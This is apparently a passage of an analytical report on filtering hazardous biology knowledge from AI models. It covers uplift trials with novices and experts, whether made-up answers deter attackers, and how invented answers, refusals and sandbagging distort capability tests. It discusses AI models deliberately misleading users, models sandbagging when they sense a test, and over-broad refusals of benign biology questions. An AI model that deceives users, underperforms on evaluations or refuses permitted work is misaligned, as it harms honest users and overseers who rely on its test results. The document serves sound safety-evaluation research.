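People rarely have only one source. They can search the web, ask a second model or try the advice and see whether it works. Two models that guess independently will usually give different answers, and the disagreement is a warning. This comparison can fail if both models estimate the missing value from the same related facts, as the model did with the melting point of the mixed oxide.

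An answer with some errors can also be useful. If a plan has 20 steps and 18 are right, the reader has two problems to solve instead of 20, and someone with training may find and fix both. According to The Economist, many researchers, including Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, worry particularly about people with some expertise. Such people are also the most likely to catch an invented detail.

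Finally, better models make fewer mistakes. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Filtering the pretraining data would still leave gaps in a stronger model's knowledge, but the model may be able to work out more of the missing facts by reasoning.

### A small model of one missing fact

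A simple calculation helps weigh these arguments against each other. Suppose someone needs one fact that the model lacks. Let q be their chance of finding it elsewhere, b the chance that they trust the model's answer, g the chance that the model's guess is right, and d the chance that they catch a wrong guess.

After an abstention, the person looks elsewhere and succeeds with probability q. After an invented answer, their chance of success is

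(1 − b)q + b[g + (1 − g)dq]

The first term covers people who distrust the answer and look elsewhere. The second covers people who trust it, who succeed if the guess is right or if they notice it is wrong and then find the fact elsewhere.

All the numbers here are illustrative. With q = 0.2, b = 0.8 and d = 0.5, an invented answer that is never right cuts the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.12. If the guess is right one time in ten, the chance is 0.19, so a modest rate of lucky guesses cancels most of the protection. Setting the two chances equal gives the value of g at which inventing an answer protects no better than abstaining:

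g = q(1 − d) / (1 − dq)

Trust, b, drops out of this formula. It affects how much difference an invented answer makes, but not whether the answer helps or hinders. The table keeps b at 0.8 and varies the other quantities.

| Found elsewhere (q) | Error caught (d) | Success after "I don't know" | Success if the guess is never right | Success if the guess is right 1 time in 10 | Break-even g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
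| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The last row matters most for filtering training data. If a fact is very hard to find elsewhere, abstention already protects well, and even a small chance of a lucky guess makes an invented answer worse than no answer. Here an invented answer raises the person's chance of success from 2% to 9%. Invented answers protect best when the fact is easy to find, but then filtering it out achieved little.

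The size of g depends on the fact. It may be close to zero for an arbitrary value that has to be exact, but could be much higher for a partly derivable value, where a guess only has to be close enough to work. Calderon and colleagues found a 5–20% success rate for apparently unlearned Wikipedia facts. That range includes the 11% break-even value in the first row, although such facts may be easier to guess than laboratory details.

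The formula covers a single fact, but a real project may need several. If someone needs five facts and the chances are independent, success is about 13 times less likely after invented answers that are never right than after abstentions. With g = 0.1, the reduction is less than a fifth. The formula also ignores time. Someone who eventually catches every error (d = 1) is no less likely to succeed than after an abstention, but may take months longer. The delay could matter if the person gives up or the police find them first.

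A filtered model can't make sure its guesses are wrong, because it doesn't know the right answer. A model that knows the answer could avoid it and keep g near zero, but the dangerous fact would still be in its weights, where someone might extract it with a jailbreak or further training.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only non-pathogenic materials. The chatbots were leading models of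 mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. Because the actual rates were much lower, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

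Less strict measures favoured the chatbots slightly. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

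The chatbot group had a lower rate of full success than the internet group on only one task, assembling DNA, where the gap was 2.8 percentage points. On this task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots asked for materials sooner than the internet group but got the right ones at about the same rate, so the errors seem to have used up the time the chatbots saved. The gap is too small to show that the errors left the chatbot group worse off than the internet group.

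Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told The Economist that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". He also said that newer models seem less likely to make up plausible but wrong sequences. His group plans to run a follow-up trial later in 2026.

Hong and colleagues, like Ouagrham-Gormley, suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Between the second and eighth weeks, however, participants who used chatbots became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without chatbots became more convinced that the models would have helped. The chatbot users may have noticed errors, or they may only have been disappointed with their progress.

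The laboratory also made some errors easier to catch than they would be for a person working alone, because participants could try each task as often as they liked and get sequencing results for their DNA within a day. This raises d in the calculation.

### Novices with several chatbots

Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, the non-profit SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect when they tested novices on computer-based tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without chatbots on successive tasks. Another 47 with a science background and programming experience mostly did one longer task each, either with or without chatbots. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

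Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported 4.16-fold improvement is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The chatbot group did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virus-design task in which both groups received a key research paper, which probably left less for the models to add.

Participants generally did not trust the models' answers blindly. The researchers report that 83.1% tried to verify some of the answers and that 51.9% expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. These percentages match counts out of 77, but the study lists only 57 participants, so they may count each person's work on each set of tasks separately.

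Checking did not protect people from confident mistakes, though. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with chatbots scored about 45% on average and those with only the internet scored about 35%, so ordinary web research also misled people. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, because the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. A novice therefore has good reason to trust a chatbot in general, which would make an occasional false answer more likely to mislead them.

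Zhang and colleagues say they "observe" that refusals are often less effective than plausible but incorrect information. Their experiment could not test this claim because it compared people with and without chatbots, rather than a model that refused with a model that misled. Refusals also seem to have been rare, since 89.6% of those with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

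Scale AI's own summary of the study says only that false answers "may be more effective" than refusals, but *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post by thinkingaides drafted with a chatbot's help, calls the superiority of misdirection the study's most actionable finding. The post also objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, which would further weaken any conclusion about refusals.

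### Plans with critical errors

Anthropic has run several trials of whether its models help people plan or carry out dangerous biological work. A 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and basic procedures showed no sign of uplift. In 2025, Anthropic asked participants to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8–10 people and up to two days to work, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The group with a version of Claude without safeguards scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures than the group with only the internet.

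Anthropic examined errors more closely in a later trial, reported in its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical failure, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The table gives the averages for the groups that used a model.

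| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures, but the biologists who used Mythos did significantly better than those with only the internet. A model can therefore help people a great deal and still leave errors that would ruin the result. The group using Opus 4.6 did worse than the group using the older Opus 4.5, so newer models don't always make fewer errors, although the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work and the others had three.

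Mythos made about as many critical errors working alone as biologists did working with it. This suggests that the biologists removed few of the model's errors or replaced some with their own. The comparison is rough because the model had extra tools when it worked alone and wrote only five protocols that way.

Separately, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. They found that it stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps and seldom challenged a flawed idea. Several agreed that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise partly because errors are hard to recognise outside one's own field. This is Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applied to experts, and it means that users may overstate how much a model helped them.

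Many readers will know these results from "Bio hazards", an article that The Economist published online on 5 May 2026 and that other websites have copied under various dates. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* is part of the same headline. The article takes its account of Mythos from the system card but merges two exercises. It describes a trial in which ten biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, then quotes an evaluator who said that the model's suggestions "would actually guarantee failure". In the system card, that remark comes from the specialists' exercise and describes one specialist's experience. The article's general point stands, because the trial did find technical gaps in even the best plans.

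The article also omits the system card's finding that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, which led Anthropic to describe the model as multiplying abilities that people already have. Errors that stop a novice may only slow down an expert.

### Did anyone notice the errors?

All these trials measured how much a model helps. None tried to deceive participants or used a model with a deliberate gap in its knowledge. The errors participants saw were ordinary mistakes by models that had learned a good deal about the subject. A low success rate in the chatbot group may reflect wrong answers, weak laboratory skills or poor questions, and the trials can't separate these causes.

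None of these studies reports how often participants noticed a wrong answer, which is d in the calculation. The closest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' analysis of what participants wrote. A language model labelled the responses and found that those written with chatbots were 37.2 percentage points more likely to correct a major error, though the plausible range is wide, from 5.6 to 66.5 points. The measure doesn't show whether the participant caught the chatbot's mistake or the chatbot caught the participant's.

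Hong and colleagues recorded every chat and search, so their logs could show which wrong answers people followed, but they report only that models often gave wrong sequences and materials. In Anthropic's trials, graders found errors after the participants had handed in their work. The participants had missed those errors, but the grading doesn't show how many others they caught while working.

For now, b and d can only be guessed. The trials suggest that novices trust chatbots fairly readily, check them often and still miss many errors, which fits the assumption that false answers mislead some people. But the novices were volunteers or paid participants with limited time. Someone who intends harm might be more suspicious and persistent, or more careless.

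### Misleading people on purpose

Some researchers have designed systems that deceive on purpose. *Learn to Disguise* (2024) trains a model to answer harmful questions with safe material on a related subject, without appearing to refuse. Asked how to steal jewellery from a shop, such a model might write about shop security. *HoneyTrap* (2026) instructs a model to answer harmless questions directly but to mislead suspected attackers, wasting their time and resources by simulating progress while revealing nothing harmful. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers instructed a model to give convincing but deliberately flawed answers to harmful requests. Such answers can also distort safety tests.

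A deliberately flawed answer is a lie, which conflicts with the honesty that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want from their models. A disguised reply may contain only true statements, and a model can refuse for safety reasons without saying anything false.

Defenders may be right that a person who plans mass murder has no claim to a truthful answer, but that doesn't settle how to train a model that millions of other people use. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the habit of refusing spread from mathematics to factual questions. Training a model to lie about biology could likewise make it less honest about other subjects, though none of these studies tested this.

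### Honest users and accidents

The model must also decide whom to deceive. Suppose a million people ask about a sensitive subject and 100 of them intend harm. A system that correctly flags 90% of them, and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, would deceive 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for rare offenders among many honest users faces the same problem.

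Existing safeguards already flag many harmless questions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Fable 5 to hand the user over to an older model. This is an inconvenience, but if the same system gave false answers instead, a researcher could waste months on a flawed experiment, and a doctor treating someone exposed to a toxin could harm the patient. False answers trained into a model would go to everyone who asked, whatever their intent.

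Defenders could reserve deception for cases with strong evidence of harmful intent and refuse in all others. This would spare most honest users, but the model would also mislead fewer dangerous people. Attackers who reveal their intent so clearly are also likely to be careless, and reporting them to the authorities might stop them more reliably than deception would.

Wrong instructions can also cause accidents. A false quantity or temperature may start a fire or release something toxic, which could also hurt neighbours. Correct instructions for a weapon would be worse, but a model can instead refuse or abstain, which gives the person no instructions at all. A disguised reply with only safe material also avoids this danger, though a careful reader may notice that it doesn't answer the question.

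Deception also works less well once people know about it. In the first row of the table, if trust falls from b = 0.8 to 0.2, an invented answer that is never right lowers the person's chance of success only from 0.20 to 0.18. Developers could try to keep the practice secret, but researchers have already published several such methods, and anyone could expose it by comparing a model's answers with reliable sources.

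Defenders of made-up details reasonably argue that people who intend harm can't rely on a model's true answers if they know it may lie to them, so suspicion may deter them. But honest scientists would become suspicious too, and they ask far more questions.

Developers might offer verified researchers a version of the model that always answers truthfully. Anthropic already exempts some users from its blocking classifiers under access controls. That arrangement works with refusals because a researcher who is refused knows to apply for an exemption, whereas one who receives a convincing false answer has no reason to apply.

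## Do made-up hazardous details distort tests of how dangerous a model is?

Before releasing a model, developers test what it knows about hazardous subjects, and the scores help them decide which safeguards it needs. The tests may use multiple-choice questions, short written answers, long written protocols or trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Made-up details affect scores differently in each format. Guessing on multiple-choice questions earns a predictable number of points, but a made-up detail in a written answer earns points only if the grader misses the mistake. In a human trial, a made-up detail usually lowers the score because participants have to act on it.

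### What a guess earns

In a multiple-choice test, the model only picks a letter, so when it lacks a fact it guesses instead of confabulating. The formula used earlier for filtered models converts a score of 34% on four-option questions into an estimate that the model knows (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75 = 12% of the answers. With 868 questions, chance alone could move that estimate about four percentage points either way.

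The formula fails if the model can rule out some options without knowing the answer. A model that knows none of the answers but can always eliminate two of the four options scores 50%, and the formula then estimates that it knows 33% of them. The formula also fails if the model may abstain. A model that knows 12% of the answers and leaves the rest blank scores 12%, for which the formula gives a meaningless −17%.

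Lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed on some biology tests. In several of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, the model sees 4 to 10 statements and must mark all the true ones. Random marking gets a whole question right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The researchers also gave partial credit based on how many marks they would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. Guessing earns more under this scoring, because random marks are right on half the statements on average.

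### Questions with clues in the options

O'Brien and colleagues found that models could do well on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, without knowing the biology it was meant to test. Always picking the longest option scored 46%. Three language models that saw the options but not the questions scored 50%, 51% and 55%. One of these models had a training cutoff before the test's release, so it can't have memorised the answers.

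The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way, leaving 868 of the original 1,273. The table shows how much that changed the scores, which differ by less than a point from those in their main results.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
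| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

After correction for guessing, the strongly filtered model seems to know 20% of the answers on the full test and 13% on the stricter one. The guessable questions made it look about 50% more knowledgeable than it was.

However, the filter lowered scores more on the guessable questions (by 24 points) than on the others (by 8.5). If the guessable questions tested only exam technique, the filter should hardly have affected scores on them. A model with some knowledge of biology can probably identify the one option that is a true statement, even without the question. The stricter set therefore excludes some real knowledge along with exam technique, and may understate the unfiltered model's knowledge.

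Their fill-in version avoids the problem by hiding the answer options. The researchers kept 1,076 questions and dropped 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. They also adjusted for length so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.

Clues matter less for the strongest models. The testing organisation SecureBio revised its virology test to make such shortcuts harder. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on both the old and new versions, while human experts scored 21.6% on the old one.

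### Graders who accept fluent errors

Written answers remove the options, but they add a grader who can be wrong. Let k be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, w the share that it answers wrongly and e the share of those wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the score is

s = k + e × w

Suppose, for illustration, that a model knows 5% of the answers and that the grader accepts 15% of fluent wrong ones. If the model invents answers to the remaining questions, it scores 5% + 0.15 × 95% ≈ 19%. If it abstains on them, it scores 5%. Inventing answers makes the model look almost four times as knowledgeable as it is.

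| Truly right | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Score if the model invents the rest | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 15% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 29% | 5% |
| 60% | 15% | 66% | 60% |

The error always raises the score, so a longer test doesn't remove it. Chance moves a score of 19% by about 8 points either way with 100 questions, and by less than one point with 10,000, but the extra 14 points remain in both cases. The error is largest for models that know least, so it affects filtered models most.

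If a filter cuts the share of answers a model knows from 40% to 5%, the model has lost 35 points of knowledge, but the measured loss depends on whether it invents the answers it doesn't know. With a grader that accepts about 15% of invented answers, the unfiltered model scores 49% if it invents the rest. The filtered model scores 19% if it also invents and 5% if it abstains, so the developer would measure a loss of 30 points in the first case and 44 in the second.

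A multiple-choice test with four options has the same bias, with e fixed at 25%. For a grader, testers have to measure e. It may be close to zero for short answers checked against a reference. But a long protocol may have no single correct version, and a grader who gives points for each step will find something to reward wherever the model has filled a gap with a plausible value. A language model grader might even estimate the missing value from the same related facts as the model being tested, and accept its answer.

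There seems to be no published figure for how often graders of biology protocols accept wrong details, so 15% could be far off in either direction. The best indirect evidence comes from the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat logs and laboratory notebooks of the 77 participants who had chatbots. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a set of 17, and the right method for joining them, before any practical work.

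The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 participants who asked for materials as correct, but many had requested other pieces along with the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong pieces and another four had the wrong method, so only 29 could have succeeded. Of the 56 people the lenient original scoring had passed, 27 made a final attempt that could not have worked.

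This error changed what the trial seemed to show. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The original scoring suggested that the chatbots had given good advice and the participants had lacked laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the chatbots' mistakes for part of the low success rate, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. They acknowledge that the people with the wrong materials might have failed anyway.

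The case suggests that novices miss errors, because 31 of the 60 were still using the wrong pieces or method in their last attempt, though some of those choices may have been their own and not a chatbot's. It doesn't show that fluent writing deceived anyone, because the rule was wrong about requests for materials. Zhang and colleagues' novices were often wrong when they felt completely certain, so a tester without specialist training who accepted whatever seemed certain would probably accept many wrong answers.

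### Scores that hide useful help

The opposite error occurs when a test gives no credit for a plan with any critical mistake. Nobody produced a complete protocol in Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos Preview, so everyone would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. But biologists with only the internet averaged 11.6 critical failures and those with the model averaged 4.3, according to *claude mythos preview*, a third-party wiki page. The wiki is a weak source, and its figure for another group differs slightly from Anthropic's.

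How much the difference matters depends on who is using the protocol. If a user has an independent probability r of finding and repairing each error, the chance of repairing all n errors is rⁿ. The table applies this to the two averages, with illustrative values for r.

| Chance of repairing each error | 4.3 errors | 11.6 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 38% | 8% |
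| 95% | 80% | 55% |

The two protocols are equally useless to someone who can't fix any errors, so the pass-or-fail score is right in that case. But someone who fixes four errors in five is about five times as likely to succeed with the protocol written with the model's help. Real errors differ in difficulty and often depend on one another, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

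A plain count of errors treats an invented step the same as a missing one. A reader can see that a step is missing and look it up, but nothing marks a value as invented. If two protocols each have four critical failures, the one with four visible gaps is probably more useful to a skilled reader than the one with four confidently stated inventions. Graders could record whether each failure is an omission or an invention.

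In its 2025 planning trials, Anthropic asked biodefence experts to grade each plan with a detailed rubric. It called such trials imperfect proxies for real events, partly because they leave out how persistent a person is. Persistence affects r directly, since someone with months to work can repair more errors than a participant with two days.

### Ignorance, refusal and deliberate underperformance

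A low score may mean that the model lacks the facts, but a model also scores low if it refuses to answer or sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability.

Refusals alone can change a model's score substantially. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, to approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. The scores alone would make Astra seem much less knowledgeable, although the two models have the same knowledge. Among the questions they answered, GPT-Rosalind-6 was right about 86% of the time and Astra about 89%. These percentages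 are rough, because OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts and may have counted refusals differently.

Testers score refusals differently. Zhang and colleagues gave a refusal zero points when they ran models on a long virology task. SecureBio leaves out refused questions and calls the result a refusal-corrected score. Infobae reports that OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a right answer, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. The table applies all three rules to an illustrative model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses 30.

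| Treatment of refusals | Score | Assumption about the refused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 50% | The model knew none of the answers |
| Leave out | 71% | It would have done as well as on the others |
| Count as right | 80% | It knew all the answers |

Whether refusals count as right can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 78.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high biological capability, but it scores 85.0% if refusals count as right. Counting them as right is a sensible precaution for a model that may know the answers, but for a filtered model it would hide the effect of the filter. A model that had learned nothing about the subject and refused every question would score 100%.

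Refusing a single question is also weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded their reports. Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and two open-weight models scored 85%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but it probably knew something about the subject, since its predecessor wrote a good report on it.

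Models sometimes refuse without saying so. In SecureBio's tests, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous input in a hazardous task with a harmless one and carried on. In another assessment of OpenAI's models, SecureBio found that the models regularly steered sensitive questions towards safer answers. A grader who compares such a reply with a reference answer may mark it wrong and conclude that the model doesn't know the answer.

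Refusal rates also vary between versions of a model and over time. That early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests on the hazardous task, while the updated version OpenAI supplied after SecureBio's interim report refused all of them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures refusals separately from knowledge, using 542 prompts that experts sorted into three levels of risk. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. A knowledge test that scored refusals as zero might have shown a similar jump even if the model had learned nothing.

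Sandbagging is harder to detect because the model gives an answer. To sandbag, a model needs some sign that it is being tested, and models are getting better at noticing such signs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, judging by its internal representations, seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while some of the newer model's biology scores fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worries that the model may be sandbagging. The drop may be ordinary variation, since in SecureBio's own tests GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on two virology tests and one about human pathogens, and lower on two others.

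A multiple-choice test can expose careless sandbagging. On 200 four-option questions, a guessing model should score between about 19% and 31%. A model that scores 10% must have recognised many of the right answers in order to avoid them. But the test can't distinguish a model that deliberately picks at random from one that knows nothing.

Testers who have a model's weights can get better evidence by training it further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Models whose knowledge had only been suppressed by circuit breaking quickly regained it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. A score that stays low after unrelated training is therefore more likely to reflect real ignorance. Pushing a safety-trained model into answering gives only weak evidence of what it knows, because it may invent the answer.

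### How developers scored biology in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview combines judgments by specialists, two trials with human participants and automated tests. The specialists gave the model's help a median rating of 2 out of 4, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card. Such ratings can be too high if specialists miss errors outside their own field, as one of them warned.

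In the card's other trial, participants planned a catastrophic attack, and graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed. Judging these two things separately helps keep made-up details from distorting the result, because a plan full of impressive but made-up details should be rated unlikely to succeed.

Red-teaming, in which testers search for ways a model could cause harm, can also miss real dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. Results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. OpenAI corrected SecureBio's score for GPT-6 Astra on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original figure came from a version with web search, unlike the other models' figures.

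OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests. Judging by their titles, they cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, knowledge of biological risk and predictions about proteins and viruses, and none is specifically about hallucination or abstention. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6, but treats this as a general trait, alongside flattery and tone. The two cards therefore show how often a model is right about biology and whether it hallucinates less overall, but not how often it invents an answer to a hazardous question when it lacks the fact.

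A bias of a few points in test scores matters most when developers face a close decision about how dangerous a model is. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### What a better test would record

A better test would count right answers, wrong answers, abstentions and refusals separately, and count replies that change the subject without saying so as refusals. The table shows three illustrative models that each answer 20 of 100 written questions correctly. The last column gives their scores from a grader who marks 15% of wrong answers as correct.

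| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Refused | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
| B | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 21.5% |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 21.5% |

Model A looks the most dangerous but has no more knowledge than model B. B and C have identical scores, but C may be able to answer 70 more questions, and a developer would need to test it again without its safeguards to find out. With all four counts, testers who know how often the grader accepts wrong answers could also subtract the points a model earned that way.

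These tests should also record the model's stated confidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar approach in OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results from seven academics and has the model estimate the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, they can't be in the training data, so the model has to predict them.

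A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25, while one that claims 90% confidence and is right half the time scores 0.41, so false confidence scores worse than admitting ignorance. Twenty-one results are too few to measure calibration well. Even if a model says 70% every time and is perfectly calibrated, the share of supported hypotheses could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 90%.

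Finally, testers could measure how often graders and novices catch errors by having specialists write plausible wrong answers and mix them with the model's replies. The share of these answers that graders accept gives e. The share that novices catch gives an estimate of d, the chance of noticing a wrong guess in the earlier calculation about people who intend harm. This would take a lot of specialists' time, and a test on a dangerous subject would expose novices to hazardous answers. A harmless stand-in such as medicine, which Rathi and Radford used to study filtering, would avoid that risk.
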